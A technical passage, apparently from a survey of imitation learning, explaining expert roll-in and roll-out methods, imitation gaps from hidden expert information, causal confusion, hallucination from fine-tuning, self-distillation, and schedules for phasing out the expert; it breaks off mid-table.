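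4. The state, action and cost join the records from earlier rounds, and the learner trains on all of them to choose actions with low cost.
5. After the last round, the trainer keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

The records estimate $Q^{\pi^e}(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ and then letting the expert $\pi^e$ act. (Since this expert may be beatable, $\pi^*$ now stands for the best possible policy.) By the identity Viano and colleagues started from, the learner's gain over the expert equals the expected total advantage of the actions it takes during a run, where the advantages are measured with the expert's values. A learner that copies the expert therefore gains nothing, but it does better than the expert if it picks a better action wherever the estimates show one.

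But the scores only measure what a single change can achieve. Suppose the expert walks from A to a goal in 10 minutes. A side path leads from A to B in one minute, and a bridge leads from B to the goal in four. The expert never uses the bridge, and from B it would walk back to A and take its usual route. AggreVaTe scores the side path at 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 minutes, so the learner stays on the 10-minute route. If the learner happens to reach B, it does learn to cross the bridge, which takes 4 minutes instead of the expert's 11. But the side path's score stays at 12, because it is still calculated with the expert walking from B. Finding the 5-minute route takes two changes in a row, and AggreVaTe guarantees at most a one-step improvement.

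An expert can also mislead a learner by being too skilled for it to imitate. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a short, narrow road runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The narrow road scores better because the expert drives it quickly, but no policy the learner can represent stays on it. Ross and Bagnell propose a second algorithm for such cases, NRPI, in which the expert acts until the state being scored and the learner acts from there on. NRPI works well only if the expert visits states similar to those visited by a good policy that the learner can represent.

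AggreVaTe also needs more runs than DAgger to collect the same number of training examples. A 100-step run yields 100 labels for DAgger but only one score for one action for AggreVaTe. Ross and Bagnell suggest training by plain imitation first, then refining the result with AggreVaTe.

*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to neural networks. AggreVaTeD uses gradient descent to make actions with good expert scores more likely, and does not need to store data from earlier rounds. Its best policies beat the expert by 25 percent on CartPole, 5.8 percent on Acrobot and 5.4 percent on a simulated walker, and reached 97 percent of the expert's reward on a simulated hopper.

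If the expert is optimal, the learner only needs to look one step ahead. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues illustrate this with a branching tree in which only the end points have costs. A tree with 20 levels has about a million states. An optimal expert's values show which branch to take at each of the 19 forks, whereas a reinforcement learner has to sample costs from about 500,000 end points.

Step 5 of the algorithm matters because the last policy can be bad. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give an example in which the learner picks one number $x$ and uses it for both steps of a task. The first step moves the system to state $10x$. The cost is the squared gap between that state and $x$, so $x=0$ is perfect. If the learner starts at 1, it reaches state 10, where the expert would choose 10, so it switches to 10. The next policies are 55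 and 220, and the cost rises from 81 to almost 4 million. With a multiplier below 1, the same procedure converges to 0. Cheng and Boots show that regularization can restore stability.

### Who leads in and who finishes

The roll-in policy leads to the state where the learner tries an action, and the roll-out policy finishes the task. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, compared the possible pairings:

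| | Expert finishes | Expert or learner finishes, at random | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert leads in** | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| **Learner leads in** | Can miss better local choices | Favored | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

"Inconsistent" means that a learner can get a perfect training score and still perform badly. One counterexample has only two decisions. The learner first chooses between *a* and *b*. After *a*, it chooses between *c* and *d*, and after *b*, between *e* and *f*. The expert picks *a* and then *c*, which incurs no loss. The expert would also do well after *b*, because it would pick *f*.

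Suppose the expert both leads in and finishes. The learner then trains at the first decision and at the one after *a*, but never at the one after *b*. When it tries *b*, the expert finishes with *f*, so *b* looks as good as *a*. The learner may settle on *b* and still get a perfect score in training. When it acts alone, it reaches the decision it was never trained on and picks *e*, the worse action, half the time. If the learner leads in instead, choosing *b* takes it to that decision during training, and it learns that *f* is better.

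The bridge example shows the weakness of the first entry in the second row. Chang and colleagues' algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), addresses this by having the expert finish with probability $\beta$ and the learner otherwise. The side path then takes $12\beta+5(1-\beta)$ minutes on average, while the usual route takes 10. At $\beta=0.5$, the side path averages 8.5 minutes, and it is faster than the usual route for any $\beta$ below about 0.71.

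LOLS bounds a weighted sum of two shortfalls, one relative to the expert and one relative to the best single changes to the learner's own policy. The learner therefore ends up either close to the expert and hard to improve by any one change, or well ahead of the expert. The bound assumes that the learner can fit the scores well. Reaching a policy that no single change improves can also be slow. Chang and colleagues construct tasks in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates exponential in the horizon.

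Their clearest experiment was on dependency parsing, in which a program works through a sentence and decides which word each word depends on. The optimal expert always led to the best parse still reachable. The suboptimal one made the right choice when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise, and the bad one always chose arbitrarily. The scores are the percentage of words attached to the right parent, with $\beta=0.5$ for the mixture:

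| Leads in | Finishes | Optimal expert | Suboptimal expert | Bad expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Expert | Mixture | 89.7 | 87.2 | 65.4 |
| Expert | Learner | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| Learner | Expert | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Learner | Mixture | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

The bottom row doesn't use the expert, so its spread of 0.7 points is a rough estimate of the noise. By that standard, the mixture matched expert roll-outs when the expert was optimal and clearly beat them when it was not. The mixture also beat the learner's own roll-outs when the expert was bad, which the theory does not explain. Expert roll-in was usually worse than learner roll-in. The one exception was with an optimal expert and learner roll-outs, where expert roll-in gave 88.2 percent and learner roll-in gave 86.9.

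Mixing can reduce accuracy when the expert is good. In part-of-speech tagging, where the expert was optimal, accuracy was 95.6 percent when the expert finished and 94.1 percent with the mixture. In a network-intrusion task with a bad expert, all three methods with learner roll-in had an average cost of 0.27, compared with 1.67 when the expert did both the roll-in and the roll-out.

### Looking *k* steps ahead

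LOLS picks who finishes at random. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, instead let the learner act for $k$ steps and then use an estimate of the expert's value for everything after that. Their method, THOR, looks for a policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_i+\gamma^k\,\hat V^e(s_k)\Big]$$

from each state. Here $r_i$ is the reward $i$ steps ahead, the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less, and $\hat V^e$ is the estimate of the expert's value. With $k=1$, this is AggreVaTe's objective, and with unlimited $k$ it is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the bridge example, $k=2$ is enough, because the score of the side path then includes the crossing.

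Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between $\hat V^e$ and the value function of the best possible policy. It includes both the expert's own shortcomings and any error in estimating its value. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes the $k$-step objective from every state, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\varepsilon$$

The score of each $k$-step plan weights the estimate by $\gamma^k$, so an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the estimate shifts the score by at most $\gamma^k\varepsilon$. A learner that picks the worse of two plans because of this error therefore loses at most $2\gamma^k\varepsilon$. It can repeat the mistake every $k$ steps, with each loss discounted by a further $\gamma^k$, and summing these losses gives the bound.

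With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=1$, and without the factor of 2, the bound is 19 for $k=1$, about 1.5 for $k=10$ and about 0.08 for $k=50$. Sun, Bagnell and Boots use an example to prove how badly $k=1$ can do, and it also shows where these numbers come from. In effect, a road has a free lane and a toll lane, each stretch in the toll lane costs 1, and the driver can switch lanes before every stretch. The correct future costs are 0 in the free lane and 1 in the toll lane, but the estimates are slightly above 0.5 for the free lane and slightly below it for the toll lane. A driver who looks one step ahead always takes the toll lane and pays a discounted total of 19.

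Now suppose the driver plans ten stretches, carries out the plan and then makes another. The driver can base every choice on the actual tolls except the last one in each plan, which still depends on the faulty estimate. The driver pays one toll every ten stretches, for a total of about 1.5. With plans of fifty stretches, the total is about 0.08.

The worse the expert's value estimates are, the more steps of its own experience the learner must use before relying on them. To keep the bound at 1 or less with $\gamma=0.95$, again without the factor of 2, $k$ must be at least 14 when $\varepsilon=1$, 47 when $\varepsilon=10$ and 90 when $\varepsilon=100$. The required $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the error, so even a poor estimate can shorten the task considerably. A single $k$ is crude when the expert is reliable only in some states, and other methods choose between expert and learner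 state by state.

A larger $k$ makes the scores noisier. If each reward carries independent noise of the same size, a ten-step score at $\gamma=0.95$ has 6.6 times the variance of a one-step score. The learner also has to work out which of its $k$ actions produced the result, so it needs more rollouts.

The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains a single policy that is best over $k$ steps from every state. Sun, Bagnell and Boots give the example of tables with a separate entry for each state, but even the class of all such tables can lack a policy like this. On the toll road, the best plan uses the toll lane only at its last choice. The last choice of one plan is the first choice of another, so a table would need two different actions for the same state. The driver above avoids this conflict by finishing each plan before making a new one, which a policy that depends only on the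 current state can't do. For a small network, the formula is more useful as a guide to choosing $k$ than as a guarantee.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots trained an expert, estimated its values from a batch of recorded runs, and did not use the expert again. They ran each method with 25 random seeds. In four control tasks with continuous actions, good performance required a $k$ of about 20 to 30 percent of the horizon, and AggreVaTeD, which uses $k=1$, learned very little. In Acrobot with a 200-step horizon, $k=50$ and $k=100$ clearly beat a standard reinforcement learning method. In Mountain Car, $k=1$ did well on average, although $k=10$ sometimes did much better.

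In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), a robot practices with a reward at each step equal to the increase in the demonstrator's estimated value. With a discount factor near zero, this approximates a one-step improvement on the demonstrator. A larger discount factor makes the robot look further ahead, but the reward still favors states in which the demonstrator performs well. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025), the robot looks ahead using a learned world model. It trains this model and a reward model on expert data and its own attempts, then uses both while acting to plan recoveries from its mistakes.

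### Finishing a language model's text

Text suits these methods because a trainer can restart any model from any point in a draft. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, used a supervised fine-tuned model as the expert, which they call the guide. They compared AggreVaTeD with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a variant called PPO++, in which the guide writes some of the openings. On summaries of Reddit posts, they measured the score from a learned reward model and how often another language model preferred the summary to a human-approved reference:

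| Method | Leads in | Finishes | Reward score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 5.68 | 44.3% |
| AggreVaTeD | Learner, sometimes guide | Guide | 5.93 | 49.0% |
| PPO | Learner | Learner | 6.01 | 54.3% |
| PPO++ | Learner, sometimes guide | Learner | 6.11 | 55.0% |

As the theory suggests, having the guide finish improved on the guide, but by less than having the learner finish. Each result comes from one training run, so the gap between PPO and PPO++ is weak evidence that guided openings help.

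Chang, Brantley and colleagues also point out a flaw in LOLS. When the guide's scores and the learner's favor different actions, the action with the best average score may not be the best by either set of scores. Their alternative, D²LOLS, trains with AggreVaTeD and then switches to PPO++. On a task of writing positive film reviews, it averaged a sentiment score of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for LOLS, whose three runs varied a good deal.

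A very capable expert's scores can fail to distinguish good actions from bad ones. If a skilled operator took over from the espresso robot, for example, pushing the portafilter and straightening it would score the same, because the operator would succeed after either. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, found this problem in mathematical reasoning. They score each step by how much it changes the chance that another model, the prover, will solve the problem from there, and add this score to the learner's own result. The learner's result is needed because, as they note, the prover's scores alone would limit the learner to roughly the prover's level.

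One kind of prover makes $K$ attempts with the learner's own model and keeps the best. Suppose a checker can recognize correct answers, and a step raises the learner's chance of success from 5 to 10 percent. With $K=4$, the prover's chance rises from about 19 to 34 percent, which makes the step's benefit easier to detect. With $K=100$, it rises only from 99.4 to almost 100 percent. Setlur and colleagues found that a moderate $K$ above 1 worked best and that even provers weaker than the learner could help. Compared with rewarding final answers alone, using their step scores made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient and over 6 percent more accurate.

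He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, instead have the student finish after both its own steps and a teacher's replacements. This shows whether the student can make use of what the teacher suggests. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, they evaluated 30,000 steps in mathematics problems, using 128 student rollouts for each value estimate. The figures are average changes in the student's chance of success:

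| Student's original attempt | Keeping the student's step | Using the teacher's step |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | +3.2 points | +0.7 points |
| Failed | −2.1 points | +6.4 points |

Part of this contrast comes from how steps are measured. The student's steps average zero by definition, so those from successful attempts tend to be positive and those from failed attempts negative. This does not explain the gain from the teacher's steps on failed attempts, so that gain is better evidence that a teacher helps most where the student is failing. The probability the teacher gave to a student's step barely correlated with the step's value (−0.10 on successful attempts and +0.09 on failed ones).

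Having the teacher finish the student's solution can also cause problems, because the student's text may be unfamiliar to the teacher. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports that teachers solve fewer problems when continuing a student's partial solution than when starting from scratch. Reinforcement learning from the start of each problem improved a teacher's accuracy on such continuations by only 0.5 points, to 54.15 percent. Training the teacher on students' partial solutions helped more, especially late in a solution. A low score from a teacher without this training may therefore reflect its trouble continuing the student's text more than the quality of the student's last step.

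Even so, letting a teacher finish a task can reveal problems that its token-by-token scores miss. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) studied tasks in which a model has a limited number of turns to search and act. The teacher scored each extra search as reasonable, so students trained on those scores kept searching until they ran out of turns. When the teacher took over from the same states, it finished the task. The paper's remedy is to let the teacher finish from states where it and the student disagree most, and to use selected continuations to correct the teacher's scores.

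## When the expert acts on information the learner lacks

So far, the expert and the learner have mostly seen the same state, but in practice the expert often sees more. A route planner in a simulator can read the whole map while the robot that copies it has only a camera, and a person who writes an answer for a language model may have looked up the facts. Even an expert that acts perfectly can be a poor one to copy if its actions depend on information the learner lacks.

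### Two doors

Suppose two doors look alike, and a coin flip before each episode decides which one is safe. The safe door earns 1 and the other earns 0. The learner can first look through a window that shows which door is safe, but looking reduces its reward by 0.1. The expert already knows which door is safe, so it walks straight through. In the demonstrations, the expert therefore takes each door half the time, though the scene looks the same to the learner. The policy that best fits this data picks a door at random, which earns 0.5 on average. Looking first would earn 0.9, but no demonstration includes it.

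More demonstrations won't teach the learner to look before choosing a door, and neither will DAgger. If the learner happens to look, it can learn from DAgger's labels which door to take afterwards, but the expert's label at the start is always to take a door.

Letting the expert finish the task, as in AggreVaTe, can be worse. Picking a door scores 0.5 on average. Looking scores 0.9, because the expert then walks through the safe door. But standing still for one step, with a penalty of 0.05, scores 0.95, because the expert knows the safe door whether or not the learner has looked. The learner would stand still, face the same scores at the next step, and never move. Only the learner's own roll-outs show that looking is better than standing still.

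Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's best copy of it the *imitation gap*. If $o$ is what the student observes, including its memory of the episode, they show that perfect imitation gives

$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{e}(a\mid s)\;\big|\;o\big]$$

The student averages the teacher's behavior over all the states that look the same to it. The result assumes that the student can represent any policy based on its observations, so a larger network would not help.

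The average can be much worse than the best policy available to the student. In one of their examples, a student starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and sees only nearby cells. With ten cells on each side and a view of one cell, the best policy is to walk toward one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The averaged teacher moves left or right with equal probability until it sees an end, and takes about 91 steps. In a two-dimensional version, students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher's view matched their own, but much worse when it was even slightly wider.

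### Copying only what the learner can reproduce

The method of Weihs and colleagues, ADVISOR, imitates the teacher where the student can reproduce its actions and uses reinforcement learning elsewhere. An auxiliary policy, which sees only the student's observations, trains purely by imitation. The weight on imitation in a state is

$$w(s)=e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

where $d(s)$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The reward-based loss gets the remaining weight, $1-w(s)$. In front of the two doors, the auxiliary policy gives each door a probability of 0.5, so $d=\ln 2\approx0.69$. With $\alpha=10$, the weight on imitation is about 0.001. After a look through the window, the auxiliary policy can match the teacher and the weight is 1.

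Poisoned Doors is a hard task for imitation. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the student has to learn and which is the same in every episode. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. With four doors, a student that imitates the teacher as well as it can will pick at random among the three that don't need a code, for an average reward of −0.67. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning can do worse than reinforcement learning alone, because the student first has to unlearn the habit of opening those doors.

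| Task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Both, without adaptive weights | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors (reward) | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Reaching a given point in a simulated home (success) | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Finding a given kind of object there (success) | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

On the object task, reinforcement learning finished slightly ahead of ADVISOR, but ADVISOR learned faster. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR had reached 22.7 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for reinforcement learning.

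Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, set out conditions an expert must meet for its advice alone to lead a learner to the best policy given the learner's information. For experts that don't meet them, they propose ELF Distillation, which also uses the task's reward. It beat strong baselines in gridworlds and a 3D video game. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) places their work among methods that use the teacher to modify the reward, rather than those that switch to reinforcement learning once the student can no longer imitate the teacher.

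### Taking one's own guess as evidence

A learner with a memory can sometimes work out the hidden fact as it acts. But if it has trained only on demonstrations, its own actions can mislead it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model trained on the expert's records learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, because in its data the opened box always held the prize.

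The error comes from one term in Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. If the expert chose the action, then

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\pi^{e}(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

If the model chose it without knowing $\theta$, the action is no evidence about $\theta$, and the middle term has to go:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

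The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the model set itself.

The second example has five slot-machine arms. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is best should fall from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the belief instead rises to 33 percent, because an expert probably had a good reason to pull that arm. A second loss raises it to 50 percent and a third to 67 percent. In simulations of 20 pulls, two of the three runs that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs with the correct rule ended up mostly pulling the best one.

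Interaction repairs this by breaking the link between the action and the hidden fact during training. Ortega and colleagues collect labels much as DAgger does, from an expert who knows $\theta$. The model's own actions carry no information about $\theta$ in this data, so it learns to ignore them as evidence and rely on their results. Without interaction, this bias remains however large the model or the dataset, unlike the errors DAgger was designed to reduce. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert here because they don't show what would have followed if the model had picked a different action.

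Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested how often the mistake matters by varying how noisy the expert and the feedback were in a similar five-armed task. The learner that treated its own pulls as the expert's succeeded at some noise levels. At others, it repeated its first pull for 2,000 steps and so was right in only a fifth of the runs. A small change in noise could switch it between these outcomes. The learner with the correct rule matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Both learners calculated their beliefs exactly, so lack of data or capacity can't explain the difference.

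They also prove that an on-policy learner's average shortfall over a long run depends only on its eventual error rate multiplied by a recoverability constant. Their bound for behavior cloning adds up the errors from every step, so early wrong guesses can still count however long the run lasts. In simulated running tasks where only the expert knew the target speed, letting the learner see its last five steps made behavior cloning worse on average but did not sharply reduce DAgger's performance.

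These results require the hidden fact to stay the same throughout an episode, a restriction that *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) relaxes. They also require evidence to arrive without a deliberate search. Every pull of an arm produces feedback, but the learner at the two doors has to choose to look, and the expert's labels never include looking. Expert labels in the learner's states therefore correct self-delusion but do not teach the learner to seek information.

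### When the learner has the information and uses the wrong part

A similar failure can occur even when the learner has all the information it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's behavior well but fails when the network drives. If the dashboard is masked, the network learns to brake for pedestrians instead. In *causal confusion*, the learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action rather than on what causes it.

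The driver's previous actions often confuse the learner, because people tend to keep doing what they were just doing. de Haan and colleagues cite results from a driving simulator in which a network given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and tries to fix it without any interaction. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such fixes can have strong guarantees when the cause is a hidden context.

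De Haan and colleagues look for the right inputs by training one network to act on many subsets of them. They then query the expert in states where the resulting policies disagree most, or run the policies and compare their rewards. This works because the correct inputs are available, but in the two-door task, the learner can't tell from any subset of its inputs which door is safe until it looks.

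### Answers whose facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning creates an imitation gap when the writer of an answer knows facts that the model doesn't. Suppose the training answers confidently give the correct birth years of obscure painters. The model can memorize those years, but for a new painter it has learned only to give a specific year in a confident tone. If it can only narrow the answer to 50 equally likely years, the best imitation is to name one of them, which will be wrong 98 percent of the time. A false statement presented as fact is called a hallucination. Saying "I don't know" or running a search could avoid this error, but the demonstrations include neither because the writers didn't need them.

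The averaging formula predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. The size depends on how many of the answers go beyond the model's knowledge and on what else the model has learned about admitting ignorance. Self-delusion can make the error worse. In text by people who know the facts, a stated year is good evidence about the painter, so a model that has just made up a year may build the rest of its answer on it. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the conversation reveals the hidden facts and large when it leaves them ambiguous.

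Demonstrations of "I don't know" help only if they reflect what the model knows, not what the writer knows. A trainer can check what the model knows by asking it each question several times before choosing the answer to train on. Reward can also help if wrong answers score lower than "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is right more than half of the time.

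### A teacher copy that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation has an imitation gap by design, because the copy of the model that acts as teacher is given the solution and the student is not. A teacher given the solution has less need to express doubt about a step or try another approach. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues suggesting that such a teacher can suppress the student's expressions of uncertainty and harm generalization.

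Li and colleagues varied what the teacher copy saw. The figures are changes in accuracy on competition mathematics, in percentage points, averaged over five models:

| What the teacher sees | Student writes up to 256 tokens in training | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| A different problem and its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Only the final answer | −3.7 | −5.0 |

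At the longer length, a solution to the wrong problem did no more harm than the right one. Wrong final answers also worked about as well as correct ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 34.0 to 39.9 percent with correct answers and to between 40.8 and 42.2 percent with wrong ones, while a 7-billion-parameter model got worse with either. In another test, the teacher used the model's long-reasoning mode and the student did not. Training raised accuracy from 53.5 to 56.2 percent when the teacher saw a solution and to 55.4 percent when it didn't, so most of the gain came from copying a style of reasoning. With the same method, a 4-billion-parameter model fresh from supervised fine-tuning fell from 34.7 to 2.0 percent, and only 3 percent of its answers kept the required format.

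Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, found that a teacher can work better with less information. Instead of the full solution, they gave the teacher the name of a strategy, a general way of framing the problem, or just the problem's category. The best of these beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter student and 1.6 points for an 8-billion one, but the full solution was best for a 1.7-billion one. These scores use each benchmark's best checkpoint, although the framing and the category also kept a small average advantage at the two larger sizes across three training runs. All the students improved on the original model, by 3 to 8 points with the full solution. But the teachers used the reasoning mode and the students did not, so part of that improvement may again be a transfer of style.

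In both papers, the initial KL divergence between teacher and student did not predict the result. A teacher can differ from the student because it has useful information, or because its prompt has changed how it writes.

### Hiding information from the expert

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, restricted human experts on purpose. People steered a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes, while software masked the shape of the hole in their camera view. They had to try different angles until the peg went in. The recordings kept the unmasked images, so the learner saw more than its expert had. Each policy trained on 400 demonstrations with a square and a star peg, and the test used two new shapes:

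| What the expert saw | Expert's success | Robot's success, plus-shaped peg | Robot's success, elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate random noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy random noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

In a peg-insertion task, an expert who sees the hole turns the peg directly to the right angle. A learner that has trained only on squares and stars can't infer the right angle for an ellipse from an image, even though the image contains that information. Searching for the angle instead works for any shape.

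In a maze game, blindfolded players took 52 steps on average, compared with 29 for players without blindfolds, and policies trained on the blindfolded demonstrations did better in new mazes. A policy trained on enough ordinary demonstrations to match the number of steps still did poorly, so the extra data does not explain the improvement. Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on the shortfall in new tasks. One of its terms grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is how much information about the task the expert uses and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving the information reduces that term as much as doubling the number of tasks. Another term measures the expert's own errors, which is consistent with the poor results under heavy noise. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, so it does not strictly cover the robot.

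### Finding the gap and closing it

If the trainer has a record of what the expert saw, the most direct test is to train two imitators on the same demonstrations, one with the learner's inputs and one with the expert's. In the two-door task, the first would have a loss of 0.69 on held-out data and the second a loss of 0. Without that record, a trainer can look for states that look the same to the learner but in which the expert acted differently, and ask the expert why. The expert may have been choosing at random between equally good actions, which does no harm.

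Causal confusion has different symptoms. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that has low loss on demonstrations but performs badly when it acts. If removing an input such as the history improves performance, confusion is the likely cause. A learner that keeps repeating its first choice despite bad feedback may be treating its own actions as evidence. For self-distillation, the useful control is a second run in which the teacher is given an unrelated solution or none. If the gains are the same, they did not come from the original solution.

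The simplest remedy is to hide from the expert the information the learner lacks, if the trainer controls what the expert sees and the expert can still do the task. An expert that did not know which door was safe would look first, and the learner could copy that. If the expert is a trained policy, its trainer can also adapt it to the learner. Weihs and colleagues attribute this approach to Warrington and colleagues.

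If the expert must keep its extra information, the learner needs a way to get that information itself, such as a sensor, a memory or a search tool. It should then train on its own actions with the expert's labels, so that it learns from the results of those actions and not from its guesses. If it must also decide when to look for the information, the trainer also needs a reward that includes both a penalty for looking and the benefit of knowing. If the learner never tries looking on its own, a few demonstrations by someone who has to look can get it started.

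## Handing control from the expert to the learner during training

An expert helps most early in training, when the learner rarely earns reward on its own. Later, the expert can hold the learner back. A trainer who uses both imitation and reward has to decide how much influence the expert has at each stage and when that influence ends.

A one-decision task shows why imitation of the teacher has to end. Going left earns 0.6 and going right earns 1, but the teacher goes left 90 percent of the time. The student maximizes its expected reward minus $w$ times the cross-entropy between the teacher's choices and its own, which measures how poorly the student predicts the teacher. The best student under this objective goes right 15 percent of the time with $w=1$, 78 percent with $w=0.1$, and 98 percent with $w=0.01$. More training does not change these figures, because the objective rewards staying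 near the teacher.

DAgger's mixing weight, which shrinks by a fixed factor each round, is one way to reduce the expert's influence. The main alternatives are:

| Rule | The expert's part | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| LOKI | Gives the actions to copy in an opening phase | A single switch to reinforcement learning |
| Kickstarting | Adds an imitation loss in the student's states | A schedule, or a search over weights during training |
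| Jump-Start RL | Acts in the first part of each episode | A shorter opening whenever results pass a threshold |
| Q-filter | Provides demonstrations | A value estimate that favors the learner's own action |
| TGRL | Adds an imitation loss | A comparison with an agent trained on reward alone |
| MAMBA and RPI | Several experts set a standard to beat in each state | In RPI, the learner's own value once it is higher |
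| Learned expert share | Acts for blocks of steps | A shrinking advantage over the learner, and a price on its use |

### Switching once

Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, proposed LOKI, which imitates the expert for $K$ updates and then switches to reinforcement learning. The trainer draws $K$ at random between a minimum $N_m$ and a maximum $N_M$:

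$$P(K=n)=\frac{n^d}{\sum_{m=N_m}^{N_M}m^d}$$

With $d=3$, $N_m=10$ and $N_M=20$, the switch comes after update 20 with probability 19 percent and after update 10 with probability 2.4 percent. The switching point is random because imitation in the learner's own states improves the policies only on average. Any policy may be worse than the one before, so a fixed switching point could land on a bad one. With the random draw, the policy at the switch is on average about as good as the expert, if the learner can represent the expert well. Reinforcement learning then continues almost as if it had started from the expert.

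Cheng and colleagues tested LOKI on five simulated control tasks with 25 random seeds, using a partly trained policy as the expert. On a two-legged walker, pure imitation matched the expert after about 15 updates and then stopped improving. Reinforcement learning had needed 100 updates to produce that expert. LOKI learned as quickly as imitation at first, then passed the expert and eventually matched a run that started from the expert's network. THOR, which relies on an estimate of the expert's value, did worse than plain reinforcement learning on three walking and hopping tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the value estimate being inaccurate in the learner's states, since it came only from the expert's runs.

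A switch can also fail because the learner's value estimates are still inaccurate. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, called the critic, to estimate values, and use its estimates to adjust the policy. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to a medium level and then continued training it with an untrained critic. The critic's estimates were so misleading that the policy lost much of what it had learned. LOKI reduces this risk by training its value estimates on the learner's runs during the imitation phase.

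### Fading out an imitation loss

Kickstarting, a method by Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses reward from the beginning. The student acts, and at update $k$ its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{RL}}+w_k\,H(\pi_{\text{teacher}},\pi_{\text{student}})$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy from the one-decision example and $w_k$ falls over time. Schmitt and colleagues trained a large network with a smaller, weaker one as its teacher on 30 tasks in 3D worlds. A score of 100 means human performance on every task, and the teacher's final score was 39.7.

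| Weight on imitation | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| None (reward alone) | 31.1 | 51.9 |
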